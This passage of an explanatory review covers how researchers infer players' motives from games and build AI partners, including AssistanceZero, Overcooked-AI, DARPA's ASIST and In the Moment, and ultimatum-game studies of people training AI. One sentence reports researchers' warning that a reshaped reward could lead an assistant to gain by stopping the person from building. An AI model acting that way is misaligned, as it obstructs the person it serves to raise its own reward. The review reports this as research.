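| New game, same motive | Partly passed: predicts choices in some new games | Not tested: new gambles only |
| Changed instructions | Did poorly when only the model's instructions changed | Not tested |
| Stated reason removed | Cannot be applied: gives no reasons | Not tested with people |
| New people | Passed | Not tested separately |

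No published model trained on real people's choices has passed all four tests. The second and third would reveal the most about why people choose as they do, but they require new experiments with people. Researchers can run the fourth on data they already have.

### Models that learn new games as people do

Reasoning models can also be compared with people without first being trained on human play. In *Reason to Play* (May 2026), Botos, Kumar and colleagues did this using records of 32 people who had learned simple video games inside a brain scanner. The games showed only coloured squares, and players had to work out the rules and the goal. Each person played six games with nine levels each.

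Eight language models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families played the same games from text descriptions. They wrote out their reasoning at each step and could reread it later. They also received a general description of such games, with hints on how to discover rules.

The researchers counted how many steps each player needed to win a level for the first time, then measured how far each model's results were from the human ones. A score of 0 means no difference. The closest model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, scored 0.28, and the furthest scored 0.65. Two programs that learn by trial and error scored above 3 because they needed far more practice. A program with built-in knowledge of the kinds of rules possible in such games scored 0.49.

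The match is impressive for models that had never trained on these games, but it covers only the levels the models won. People solved 75% of levels, while the models solved between 11% and 65%. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra play unfamiliar games much better, but that doesn't necessarily mean they play more like people.

People and models differed more clearly after the first win. People needed a median of 32 steps to win the same level again, while the models needed between 45 and 88. Some of the Qwen models repeated their first winning route exactly, even when they had explained the level correctly and described a shorter route in their written reasoning. This was less common in larger Qwen models and almost absent in the DeepSeek models.

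Botos and colleagues also fed the models the situations the human players had seen, and used the models' internal activity to predict the players' brain activity. In visual areas, the correlation between predicted and actual activity reached 0.07 to 0.10 for the best models, compared with less than 0.015 for the programs that learn by trial and error. The models also did better by a similar margin in areas involved in planning and movement. Correlations this low are normal for such noisy recordings.

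The researchers measured the models' internal activity before the models had written any reasoning. Hints about the game and cutting the history of play to a tenth of its length made little difference to how well this activity matched the brain data. Botos and colleagues conclude that the match reflects how the models represent the current state of the game rather than how they learn or plan. The model that best matched the brain data was also not the one that played most like people. So far, the brain data show that models and people register similar things about a game, but not whether they choose moves for similar reasons.

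### Generated reports in place of human ones

The comparison by Borchers and colleagues, published in February 2026, gives researchers a reason not to let a language model write think-aloud reports, even if it can predict people and write fluent explanations. They may still be tempted, because using a model would save them the recording, prompting and transcription.

The thoughts GPT-4.1 generated were tidier than the chemistry students' and had little in common with them. The average similarity was 0.16 on a scale where 1 means the same content, and it rose only to 0.19 when the model was also given the problem, the student's earlier answers and the tutor's feedback.

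The model greatly overestimated how well students would do. Students got about 36% of steps right, but the model put their average chance of success at 69%, and at 83% when it had the extra information. It could barely predict which steps a student would get right, scoring 0.53 and 0.57 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5. A second, smaller model also overestimated the students.

Borchers and colleagues suggest that language models learn mostly from experts' finished solutions, which leave out the hesitation and the mistakes. The models also don't have a limited working memory that can be overloaded, or any frustration to express. The study covered only 10 students and one subject, and the researchers gave the model only a brief instruction to think like a novice. A newer model with better instructions, or one trained on real think-aloud reports as the researchers recommend, might come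 much closer to how novices think aloud.

Even a model that sounded exactly like a student would have no information about the player beyond the moves and the situation, which the researcher already has. It could give the most common reason for a move, or give each reason as often as players in general have it, but it couldn't identify a particular player's reason.

Overly tidy reports would probably also leave out many slips and misread rules, so a system trained on those reports could treat players' mistakes as preferences.

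Researchers can still use generated reports to try out software before any players arrive, or to draft questions to ask players during a pause in the game. Generated reports can also help train an agent meant only to play well, as some of the reasoning in Game-TARS did. But researchers need a player's own report for evidence about why that player made a move.

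## Artificial partners that act on what they infer

An artificial partner can use its estimate of a player's reasons during the game. It watches the player move, updates its estimate of what the player is trying to do, and acts on that estimate. The player's response is new evidence, which the partner uses to update its estimate again.

### One turn of the loop

Suppose a player in a building game is making a hut, a tower or a road. The AI partner can't see the plan and starts by treating all three as equally likely. The player lays a row of stones and turns a corner. If people building huts or towers do this 60% of the time at this stage, and people building roads do it 20% of the time, Bayes' rule gives the hut and the tower a probability of 43% each and the road 14%.

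If each correct move by the partner earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1 point, placing one block of the hut's walls is worth 0.43 − 0.57 = −0.14 points on average, so waiting is better. But a hut and a tower both need a foundation, so ten moves spent digging one are worth about 7 points, even though the partner still can't tell which building it is for.

Next, the player leaves a gap in the stones. The gap could be a doorway, and someone building a hut is three times as likely to leave one as someone building a tower or a road. The probability of a hut rises to 69%. One block of the hut's walls is now worth about 0.4 points, and ten are worth about 4. The partner could also ask what the player is building. If a question takes up 4 points' worth of the player's time and gets a truthful answer, asking before ten moves of work is worth 10 − 4 = 6 points, compared with about 4 for guessing.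 Asking before placing a single block would take more time than it saved.

The partner places one block, and the player breaks it. Someone building a hut would break it perhaps one time in ten, and someone building anything else nine times in ten.

| What the player does | Hut | Tower | Road | Best choice for one wall block | Best choice for ten moves of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns a corner | 43% | 43% | 14% | Wait | Dig the foundation |
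| Leaves a gap | 69% | 23% | 8% | Place it for the hut | Ask |
| Breaks the partner's block | 20% | 60% | 20% | Place it for the tower | Ask |

All these figures depend on how well the partner can predict what people do when they have a given goal, which it does using the same choice rule used earlier to infer motives. The figures also count only the next few moves, while a good partner would consider what it might learn later.

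### Partners trained with copies of themselves

By 2019, programs had beaten experts at Go and other games after practising against copies of themselves. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) tested whether such training also prepares a program to cooperate with people. An opponent's mistake can only help the program in a competitive game, but a partner's mistake can hurt it in a cooperative one. For example, a program that expects perfect play may choose a plan that earns 8 points if both players do their part, but get only 1 point because the person doesn't.

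The researchers built Overcooked-AI, a version of the kitchen game in which both players get 20 points for every soup. It has five kitchens, including a cramped room where the chefs easily collide and one where neither chef can serve a soup alone. The researchers recorded 12 to 17 games by pairs of people in each kitchen. They used half of the recordings to train a model that imitates human play, then trained a program by trial and error to score well with this model as its partner. They trained a second imitation model on the other half and used it in place of people in the first tests. Programs trained with copies of themselves scored very well together but far worse with this second model.

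Sixty people then played all five kitchens, each with one of three kinds of partner. The partner trained with the model of human play scored highest in three kitchens and about as well as the better of the other partners in the remaining two. Across all five, its lead was statistically significant over both the partner trained with copies of itself (p = 0.01) and the one trained with a changing group of programs (p < 0.01). In some kitchens, a person playing with it outscored two people playing together.

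Carroll and colleagues offer tentative observations about why the partner trained with the human model played better with people. In one kitchen, the partner trained with copies of itself used only the top pot, and would stand waiting for a soup there while the person filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, it went round in only one direction and kept bumping into people until they gave way. The partner trained with the human model used both pots and could either lead or follow.

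Training with the imitation model helped less in the two kitchens where the model predicted people badly. The model's erratic moves may also have helped simply by exposing the partner to more situations. Carroll and colleagues think this is unlikely, because the partner trained with a group of programs had also encountered some variety and did no better, but they couldn't rule it out.

Later work suggests that variety does help if there is enough of it. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes a partner trained on a deliberately wide range of conventions, or settled ways of sharing the work. Tested with 25 people on the ring-shaped kitchen, it was the only one of four programs to beat the average score people reached with an expert human partner (p = 0.045). Researchers have also tried to make partners adapt during play, which Carroll and colleagues' partner could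 not do. *CooT* (2025) reports a test of one such method in which each participant played with seven agents in each of three kitchens.

### AssistanceZero: inferring what someone is building

Both players in Overcooked-AI know that the goal is to serve soup. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) trained a partner that had to work out the goal. A person builds a house in a simplified version of Minecraft by following a transparent blueprint that the partner can't see. The space measures 11 × 10 × 10 blocks and there are ten types of block, counting air, which allows more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. Earlier studies of this kind had fewer than 20 possible goals.

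The researchers call this an assistance game, in which the person and the assistant share the same reward, but at first only the person knows what earns it. As in the hut example, a correct move earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1.

Ordinary trial-and-error learning failed. Early in training, the assistant usually put blocks in the wrong place, so it learned to build almost nothing. The researchers then rewarded it only for its own blocks and gave it extra training in choosing the right type, but it still built only 7% of the house. They warn that the changed reward could be dangerous because the assistant may benefit from stopping the person from building.

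AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered Go and chess by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero needs rules that specify what counts as winning and what position each move leads to. The assistant isn't told the goal or what the person will do next, so its network has to predict both. For every location in the space, the network gives the probability of each type of block in the finished house, so it doesn't have to list the 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. It also predicts the person's next move, suggests moves for the assistant and estimates how many more points will be earned.

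The search uses these predictions to test moves before the program makes one. The program picks a possible move, draws a likely human move from its predictions and works out how the building would change. It scores the result according to how probable each type of block is in each place, then continues from there. When it reaches a situation it hasn't tried before, it uses the network's estimate of future points. It does this 100 times for each decision during training, favouring moves that have scored well but also trying some it has neglected. The simulated human moves also change the predicted goal, so the search can find cases where waiting for more evidence leads to a better score.

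The search mattered mainly during training, when the network learned to choose the moves that the search favoured. Once trained, the assistant built 27% of the house whether or not it searched.

Training takes far more games than people could play, so the assistant practised with simulated builders. Laidlaw and colleagues based some builders on 18 recorded games played by five people, and compared these with builders that simply pursued the goal. The loss in this table is the same measure used for Centaur, so lower is better.

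| Simulated builder | Loss when predicting people who build alone | House finished after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Pursues the goal, trained by trial and error | 12.23 | 99% |
| Pursues the goal, trained like AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitates people | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitates people and searches for moves towards the goal | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | | 80% |

Builders that only pursued the goal were much faster than people and predicted people's moves poorly. Builders that only imitated people predicted those moves best, but their small mistakes added up and they built too slowly. Builders that combined imitation with a goal came closest to people overall, and assistants trained with them generally did best. So even an assistant designed to infer goals needed a good model of people's moves.

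In the final study, 16 people each built one house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate human helpers, and with an experienced human player who, like the assistants, couldn't see the blueprint. The order varied, and participants didn't know how the assistants differed. On average, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the human. They also needed significantly fewer building moves with AssistanceZero than alone.

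Participants were impressed by how the assistant learned from corrections. When it had built the walls too high and the person broke a block or two, it removed the other wrong blocks itself. The study is small. Because the researchers chose the houses, the assistant had to infer a blueprint, not a person's own wishes. It also couldn't ask questions. Laidlaw and colleagues expect that a chatbot trained in an assistance game would learn to ask, since the answers would help it earn the shared reward, but they didn't test this.

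### ASIST: advising a rescue team

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has funded two programmes on artificial partners for people who work in emergencies. In the first, Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST), software agents advised a team but did none of the physical work. According to DARPA's *ASIST*, the aim was to infer people's goals and what they knew about the situation, predict what they would need and offer suitable help.

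*Individual and team profiling to support theory of mind* (Bendell, Williams and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which three-person teams rescued victims from a partly collapsed building in Minecraft. Only the medic could identify a victim's injuries, only the engineer could see which rooms were likely to trap people, and only the transporter could detect victims from a distance. A transporter might therefore enter a dangerous room in the false belief that it was safe, which the engineer could have corrected. *Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST) Study 3* (Huang, Freeman and colleagues) describes the agents' task as deciding when to give or withhold advice, much like the choice between acting and waiting in the hut example.

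Of the 113 teams, 15 had no advisor, 14 had a human advisor and 84 had one of six AI advisors. The researchers also scored each team's potential for the task and for teamwork. AI advisors clearly improved the results of teams with low potential. But the analysis combines all six advisors, so it can't show whether these teams benefited from the inferences about their beliefs or would have done as well with simple reminders.

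Results for a single ASIST agent are more mixed. In *Effectiveness of Teamwork-Level Interventions*, Pynadath, Gurney and colleagues (2023) built an advisor that estimated qualities such as coordination and motivation but had no model of the rescue itself. It chose among seven kinds of message, including congratulations and a notice that a player was ignoring a teammate's requests. The researchers set up its model by hand and admit that this involved a good deal of guesswork.

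The 13 teams that worked with this agent had the worst mission scores but the best score for collective effort, ahead even of teams with a human advisor. They had started with weaker gaming skills than other teams, and the agent gave less advice than any other advisor. Ignored requests became less frequent in 12 of the 18 trials in which the agent pointed them out. Since it intervened when the problem was bad, some improvement might have happened anyway. However, a general reminder to help a teammate with many unanswered requests was followed by improvement in only 2 of 20 trials, so naming the person who wasn't responding may have helped.

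Even human advisors did not significantly improve task performance across the whole experiment. With about 14 teams in each group, a moderate benefit could easily have gone undetected.

A later ASIST study collected 1,160 games of bomb disposal in which the agents sent written advice and players chose from prepared replies. *Artificial social intelligence in teamwork* (Bendell, Williams and colleagues, 2025) found that teams with higher potential rated their AI advisors more favourably, but that a team's actual performance did not significantly affect its rating. Players' ratings are therefore weak evidence that an advisor helped. Adam Fouse of Aptima, a company that worked on the programme, calls the AI's ability to supply the right information at the right time "a bit limited" in ASU News' *Teaching AI about social intelligence through Minecraft* (2024).

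### In the Moment: matching a medic's priorities

DARPA's second programme, In the Moment, concerns battlefield triage, where medics decide whom to treat first. Experts disagree about some of these decisions, so an algorithm has no correct answer to learn for those. At the launch, DARPA (2022) planned to give trusted people and algorithms the same difficult scenarios, compare their decisions and calculate an alignment score that would predict trust. In *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, Turek (2024) defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate a difficult decision to the algorithm.

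McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, measured four attributes of medics:

- how far they prioritise patients according to moral responsibility for the situation (merit focus)
- how far they favour patients close to their own unit (affiliation focus)
- how much priority they give to their own safety
- whether they tend to search for more patients or stay with the ones they have

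Merit focus and affiliation focus are motives expressed as weights, like w in the onion example.

Instructions can give an algorithm such a weight. In an example from *ALIGN* (2025), a thief has worse injuries than the person who tried to stop the theft. A language model treats the thief first by default, but treats the other person first when instructed to give high weight to moral desert. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) describes another method, tested on general benchmarks and not on triage. A language model scores each option on each attribute from 0 to 1, and the program picks the option closest to the person's own scores. For someone with a merit focus of 0.8, it would choose an option that scores 0.9 over one that scores 0.2.

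McVay and colleagues tested the approach with 64 military medical staff, most of them combat medics. They measured each participant's attributes, then showed participants decisions by AI systems that matched those attributes to different degrees. Participants trusted an AI more if its decisions were closer to their own, but the correlation was only 0.22 to 0.23, so alignment accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust. The effect was clearer when people had to delegate to one of two systems, perhaps because differences are easier to see side by side. They chose the aligned AI over an unadjusted one 85% of the time.

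These results measure trust, not the quality of care. A medic who unfairly favours their own unit would probably trust an AI that does the same.

British researchers ran a similar trial in October 2025, with scenarios on a computer and in virtual reality. According to Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published in March 2026 before any findings were released, participants learned only afterwards that the "medic" they had judged was an AI. This keeps their attitudes to machines from influencing the choice.

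### When reasons helped more than moves

AssistanceZero provides the most direct comparison between inferring a person's goal and only predicting their actions. Laidlaw and colleagues also built an assistant that works like autocomplete. It learned to predict the builder's next moves without information about the goal, and it acted only when it was confident in its prediction. Simulated builders needed 245 building moves on their own. The autocomplete assistant saved them 5 moves and built 2% of the house, while AssistanceZero saved 66 and built 26%. An assistant that predicts only the next move can do little more than make that move before the person does, but one that has inferred the shape of the house can finish the roof while the person works on another part.

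But the assistant had to both predict the goal and use that prediction to plan. When the researchers added only goal prediction to the ordinary trial-and-error method, the best version built 3% of the house, compared with 7% without it. Some of AssistanceZero's lead over the autocomplete assistant may come from its practice with simulated builders, since the autocomplete assistant learned only from records of those builders building alone.

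In Overcooked-AI, a model of people's moves was enough to produce a better partner because everyone wanted to serve the same soup. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example in which players want different soups. One player dislikes onions and collects only tomatoes. The AI partner, trained with programs that all pursued the highest score, ignores this and adds onions, which makes the soup worthless. The paper proposes training the AI with programs that have many different preferences, including ones that lower the score. Recordings of people making tomato soup might also have prevented the mistake, but someone would have had to think of collecting them.

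For triage, McVay and colleagues report that the attributes predicted how people treated and evacuated patients in a much freer virtual-reality exercise, which suggests that the attributes describe more than habits in one set of questions. But the unadjusted AI had no information about the medic, so its worse result shows only that some information about the person helps. A fairer comparison, which is still missing, would use an AI that receives the medic's past decisions without the attributes, and would test both systems on predicting the medic's choice in a kind of dilemma new to both.

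## How taking part changes the way people play

People who play a game with an artificial partner often know that it is a program, and sometimes know that it is learning from them. Knowing either can change how they play, which changes the data. Psychologists use the word reactivity for a change in behaviour caused by being observed, questioned or told what the data are for. One known cause is having to explain each move. Another is hearing that one's choices will train an AI, which Lauren Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and Wouter Kool of Washington University in St. Louis have studied.

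### Rejecting money to teach a machine

The study used the ultimatum game, in which a proposer suggests how to split a sum of money and a responder accepts or rejects the split. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. A responder who cares only about money should accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers of less than about 30% of the sum.

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU Arts & Sciences' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. Responders who were told that their choices would train an AI proposer rejected more unfair offers than those who were told nothing about training, even though each rejection could cost them money.

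An earlier conference paper, *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023), describes two experiments of this kind. Each responder saw 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10, half from an AI and half from another person. Offers of $1 to $3 counted as unfair. Those training the AI saw a picture of a webcam on the screen as a reminder. Each player was paid 5% of what they had earned in one randomly chosen round. Rejecting a $3 offer therefore put 15 cents at risk, and rejecting all 12 unfair offers would have lost a player about five cents on average.

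In the first experiment, 110 people trained an AI that they expected to face in a later session, where the bonus would be three times as large, and another 103 were not told about training. The trainers accepted fewer unfair offers than the other group (p = 0.01) and about as many fair ones. The test results imply a difference of roughly a third of a standard deviation for unfair offers, so the groups overlapped a great deal.

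A selfish player could also have behaved this way, giving up a few cents to meet a more generous AI the next week. The second experiment therefore added a group of 107 people who knew that only other participants would meet their AI. They accepted unfair offers about as often as the 127 people who expected to meet their own AI (p = 0.69), and both groups accepted fewer than the 101 people in the control group, by 0.6 to 0.7 of a standard deviation. TRIADS, the university institute that funded the work, describes a further version with similar results, in which players were told that nobody in the study would meet the AI.

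| Who will meet the trained AI | Prediction if players want more money later | Prediction if players want to protect others | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player | More rejections | Uncertain | More rejections |
| Other participants | No change | More rejections | More rejections |
| Nobody in the study | No change | No change | More rejections |

The second row is good evidence that self-interest doesn't fully explain the players' choices. The third row does not fit well with the idea that they were protecting others. They may have wanted a fair AI on principle, or assumed that somebody outside the study would use it. The mention of training may also have made them think harder about fairness, or feel watched. Kool told WashU Arts & Sciences that the team had not asked players about their motives, and that the experiment might simply have brought out people's usual tendency to reject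 unfair offers.

Government Technology's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us* reports that the effect remained when the team removed the webcam picture. The picture is therefore an unlikely cause, but people who are told that an AI is learning from their choices still know that those choices are being recorded. A control group told that researchers would read every choice, with no mention of AI, would better test whether that knowledge causes the effect.

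The change in behaviour also persisted after the training ended. The team invited players to a second session, which Government Technology reports took place two or three days later, and told them that their responses would no longer train an AI. Those who had been trainers still rejected more unfair offers. Treiman and colleagues call this a habit. But a session in the earlier experiments took only about six minutes, which is not long to form a habit, and players may instead have remembered which offers they had rejected and wanted to be consistent. Either way, a researcher who brings trainers back and asks them to play normally will not get their normal play.

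### Deliberate or intuitive

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) changed what the AI learned in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*. In these three experiments, it learned to respond to proposals, which either its trainers or other participants would make in a later session.

Suppose a player is offered $2 out of $10. If they accept, an AI that learns from this will later accept $2 when the player proposes, leaving the player $8. If they reject the offer, they get nothing now and may teach the AI to hold out for $4, leaving them only $6 later. Players rejected unfair offers even though accepting would have earned them more both times.

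Treiman and colleagues conclude that people rely more on intuition when they train AI. Their result is stronger evidence that players weren't calculating their earnings than that they weren't thinking, because someone could decide after careful thought that a machine ought to refuse a bad split, and reject the offer for that reason. But if the researchers are right, a designer who wants people's considered views on how a machine should behave may get their first reactions instead.

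### Two motives in one choice

A rejection can now come from two motives, and the choice rule from earlier shows why they are hard to separate. Let the value of accepting an offer of x dollars, compared with rejecting it, be

x − d − t

where d is how much the player dislikes taking an unfair split and t is how much the player wants the machine to learn from a rejection, both in dollars. Take a player with β = 1 and d = 1. With no AI to train, t is 0 and the player accepts a $2 offer 73% of the time. If training adds t = 2, the same player accepts it 27% of the time. A researcher who leaves t out of the model will infer that d = 3 and predict that this player, with no AI learning, accepts a $3 offer half the time. The true figure would be 88%.

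More rounds won't separate d from t, because the choice depends only on their sum. A researcher can estimate the average of each by telling a random half of the players about the training. The other half show the average d, and the difference between the groups gives the average t. To separate d from t for a single player, the researcher needs one session with training and one without. The session without training has to come first, because people who have trained the AI keep rejecting offers afterwards.

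The value of t also depends on how players think the AI learns, which Treiman and colleagues didn't tell them. Two players who want the same thing from the AI could therefore produce quite different data. A player who thinks the AI is being trained to make as much money as possible has reason to punish every low offer, while one who thinks it is being trained to find the split people consider fair may feel that a few rejections are enough.

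### When the lesson is useful

Whether t is a fault in the data depends on what the model is for. A psychologist measuring how much people dislike unfairness needs d alone, and so does an AI that predicts which offers people will accept. With t mixed in, an AI negotiating for its owner would expect too many refusals and offer more than necessary.

When players give up money to influence an AI, even a few pennies, they show what they want from it. For a designer who wants to know how a machine should treat people, that choice is better evidence than a survey answer. So is a player's choice to take the time to break a block that an assistant misplaced in a building game.

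But players may teach things that no designer wants. In 2016, Twitter users deliberately trained Microsoft's chatbot Tay to write racist and anti-Semitic messages, and the company shut it down within 16 hours. Treiman and colleagues also imagine doctors who train an AI to confirm their own diagnoses. Even people who all want fairness can disagree about what it requires, for example whether a kidney should go to the patient who has waited longest or the one who needs it most urgently. The ultimatum game largely avoids this problem because it has an obvious fair split.

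It would probably be best to record how people play separately from how they want the machine to play. Players could first make choices that nobody learns from, then set the offers they would like the machine to make. The designer could use the first set of data to predict people and the second to decide how the machine should act.

### How people treat artificial partners

Players also behave differently depending on whether they think their partner is a person or an AI. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) had 2,905 people play five games in which ChatGPT sometimes made the other participant's decision. That participant still received the money, so players who treated the AI badly left a person with less of it.

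| Decision | A person decides for the partner | ChatGPT decides for the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting the partner in a trust game | 74% | 62% |
| Cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma, where defecting always pays more | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperating in a stag hunt, where cooperating pays if the partner does it too | 76% | 70% |
| Making the most common choice in a coordination game | 69% | 60% |
| Average offer in an ultimatum game | 4.81 | 4.53 |
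| Lowest acceptable offer in an ultimatum game | 4.12 | 4.17 |

The difference in the last row is tiny, which fits the St. Louis experiments, where responders treated offers from people and AI the same way. Players seem to change their behaviour mainly when they have to rely on the other side or decide how much to give it.

Players' beliefs and motives both appear to have changed. They expected less kindness from ChatGPT and said they cared less about equality when it was making the decision. The gap was no smaller when ChatGPT followed the preferences of the person it was playing for, and previous experience with ChatGPT didn't significantly reduce it. However, players made their choices for a human partner and for ChatGPT side by side, which may have encouraged some to make a distinction they would otherwise have ignored.

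In many games with bots, nobody receives the bot's earnings. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* describes an experiment with 1,198 people that varied who received them. The machine's earnings went to its programmer, to another participant, to the machine itself or to no one, and one group was told nothing about them. A considerate player might reasonably give nothing to a machine whose earnings go to no one, and a researcher who assumed that someone benefited would record this player as selfish.

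How differently people treat human and AI partners also depends on the country. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared 600 people in Japan with 604 in the United States. Each played one prisoner's dilemma or trust game with a person or an AI. In the trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or let the second player decide. The second player can then choose 70 points each, or 100 for themselves and none for the first player. Mistrust can't explain why a second player takes the 100 points, because the first player has no further move to make.

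Americans cooperated significantly less with the AI than with people, while participants in Japan cooperated equally with both. The researchers had expected the Japanese participants to exploit the AI too, though perhaps less. Americans felt bad about exploiting a person but not a machine, while people in Japan felt much the same about both. So Americans probably cooperated less with the AI at least partly because they didn't feel bad about exploiting it, and not only because they had low expectations of machines.

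The American data came from an earlier study, and the team collected the Japanese data in the summer of 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. Attitudes may have changed in both countries since then. Jiang (2025) tries to make such findings last longer by giving artificial partners features that future models are likely to share, such as wordiness.

The partner's conduct matters as well. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "machine penalty" for people's tendency to cooperate less with machines than with each other. In its experiment, 1,152 participants played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, exchanging messages with a new partner before each round. They knew whether they were playing with people or with language models. Each model had a selfish, cooperative or fair character. The fair models weighed both players' interests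 but slightly favoured their own.

People cooperated with the fair agents about as often as with other people (p = 0.3). They cooperated significantly less with the cooperative agents, which consistently kept their promises, and less still with the selfish ones. Some people evidently saw a partner that always cooperates as one they could exploit. Players were sharply divided when asked to guess how often other participants had cooperated with these agents.

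Players can cooperate at the same rate for different reasons. Players with fair agents expected more cooperation from fellow participants than players in the all-human games did, and they rated the agents as more trustworthy than people in those games rated each other. In both kinds of game, players who expected others to cooperate tended to cooperate more themselves. This suggests that the fair agents should have received more cooperation than humans did, but they received about the same amount, and players broke promises to them more often than to people. Players may still have been reluctant to cooperate with machines, with the agents' fairness making up for that reluctance.

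When a researcher infers motives from play with a known bot, the inferred w, the weight on the other player's points, applies to that bot. It probably underestimates how much an American player cares about people but may be about right for a Japanese player, so no single correction will work for everyone. The same player may also look generous with a fair agent and selfish with one that always cooperates.

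What participants know about a game can especially distort comparisons between groups. If participants in Oliveira and colleagues' kitchen game had known that the other chef was a program, the difference between Latino and White participants might have reflected attitudes to machines as well as to sharing.

### Hiding what the partner is

The kitchen study largely avoided that problem by hiding from players that the other chef was a program. The researchers could not have relied on a real person to help, or refuse to help, on command for a whole round, and players might not have seen the help as kindness if they had known it came from a program.

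Other results suggest that hiding whether the partner is a person or an AI can keep players choosing much as they would with a person. In a version of Dvorak and colleagues' experiment, players who didn't know whether a person or ChatGPT was deciding averaged 0.71 on an index of how much choices raise the players' earnings, compared with 0.69 when they knew a person was deciding.

Hiding that a partner is a program disadvantages participants without their consent. A player in a cooking game who gives an onion to a program loses time and points without helping anyone, and might have declined to take part, or played differently, had they known. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that concealment makes technology less transparent and can seem deceptive. When they withheld the partner's nature without lying about it, their main results stayed the same. Withholding is milder than lying, but only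 slightly when everything about a game suggests a human partner. Experimental economists also generally avoid deception for a practical reason, because participants who learn that their last partner was a program may not believe that the next one is a person, even when it is.

*Fairness and Deception in Human Interactions with Artificial Agents* (2023) models how people play the ultimatum game differently when they know their partner is artificial. In the model, they multiply their usual offer by (1 + c_p) and the lowest offer they would accept by (1 + c_q). The averages from Dvorak and colleagues correspond to a c_p of about −0.06 and a c_q of about 0.01, so this knowledge lowers offers by about 6% and hardly changes the lowest offer people would accept.

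The model was designed to test whether artificial agents can move a whole population towards fairness by rewarding fair play, even when people don't know which partners are artificial. If they can, a platform full of hidden agents would gradually change the standards of the people it was meant to study.

### When the partner keeps learning

A partner that learns during the game gives players a reason to change their behaviour as they go. Suppose an AI proposer offers $2 out of $10 and raises its offer to $4 after two rejections. Over ten rounds, a player who always accepts $2 earns $20, while one who rejects the first two offers and then accepts $4 eight times earns $32. Rejecting the first two offers earns more in any game longer than four rounds, so even a player who cares nothing about fairness has a reason to do it. In a single round with a stranger, the same rejection would be evidence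 that the player cares about fairness.

In this record, the player refuses unfair offers early on and accepts everything later because the offers changed, even though the player's motive stayed the same. A model trained on the late rounds has no information about how the player would respond to an offer of $2. If designers retrain the AI only on recent games, it may learn that people never refuse and go back to making low offers, which players will reject again.

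Players have less reason to teach a partner when partners change. Participants in Wang and colleagues' study met a new partner every round, so they could not punish a partner and benefit later from its improvement. They could still learn over ten rounds what such partners were like, so their tenth choice may rest on different beliefs from their first.

### What researchers can do

The simplest remedy is a blind condition, in which a random group of players isn't told that an AI is learning or which partners are artificial. This shows how much the information changes behaviour on average, though not for any particular player. It works only while players can't guess. In a separate test by Dvorak and colleagues, 647 people could identify ChatGPT's decisions only when they also saw its written justifications. Players are therefore easier to keep blind in a game without messages, but messages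 are among the best sources of their reasons. Wang and colleagues' participants found the fair agents' messages clearer and more courteous than people's, which might be enough for players to identify the agents.

Researchers can also delay disclosure by letting people play, then telling them everything and asking permission to use the data. This keeps the disclosure from affecting how people play and gives them some control over the use of their data. But they have still spent their time and effort under a false impression, and those who refuse permission may differ from those who agree. *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026) lists this selection among three ways that asking for consent could change AI training data. Delayed disclosure also works properly only once per person, so it suits a single experiment better than a game people play every week.

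Freezing the partner's policy for the whole study makes the first and last rounds easier to compare, although the human player keeps learning. In the St. Louis experiments, what the instructions said about training changed how people behaved, so a player who wrongly believes that a frozen partner is learning may still try to teach it. Telling players that the partner is frozen would correct this belief, but it would also reveal that the partner is a program.

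All these methods need to be compared with games between people, which show how players behave when no machine is involved. But these games bring back the problem that each player influences the other, and they are harder to run. Of the 1,163 people who logged in to Karpus and colleagues' study in Japan, 30% left before the main task or never got a human partner. Human-only games are also the wrong standard for some purposes. If an artificial partner will work with people who know it is artificial, its designers need data on how people behave when they know that, including whether they tend to exploit it.

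## Who plays, what is at stake and what carries over

Blind conditions and frozen partners help researchers record how the people in a study normally play. Those people may still be unusual, and they may care much less about a few points in a kitchen game than about their wages or their neighbours.

### Who ends up in the data

A very large sample can still be unrepresentative. The Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened in 2016, asked visitors whom a driverless car should kill when its brakes fail. Edmond Awad and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2018 that visitors from 233 countries and territories had made almost 40 million decisions. The sample included only people who had heard of the site and chose to take part. Among those who answered questions about themselves, most were men, had been to college and were in their twenties or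 thirties. With more decisions from similar visitors, researchers could estimate those visitors' views more precisely, but they still wouldn't know what everyone else thinks.

The usual remedy is reweighting, which gives more weight to people from under-represented groups. Suppose young men are 20% of a country's adults but 700 of the 1,000 people who answer one of these dilemmas. Suppose also that 60% of the young men and 80% of the other visitors want the car to stay on its course.

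Unweighted: 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 80% = 66%

Reweighted: 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 80% = 76%

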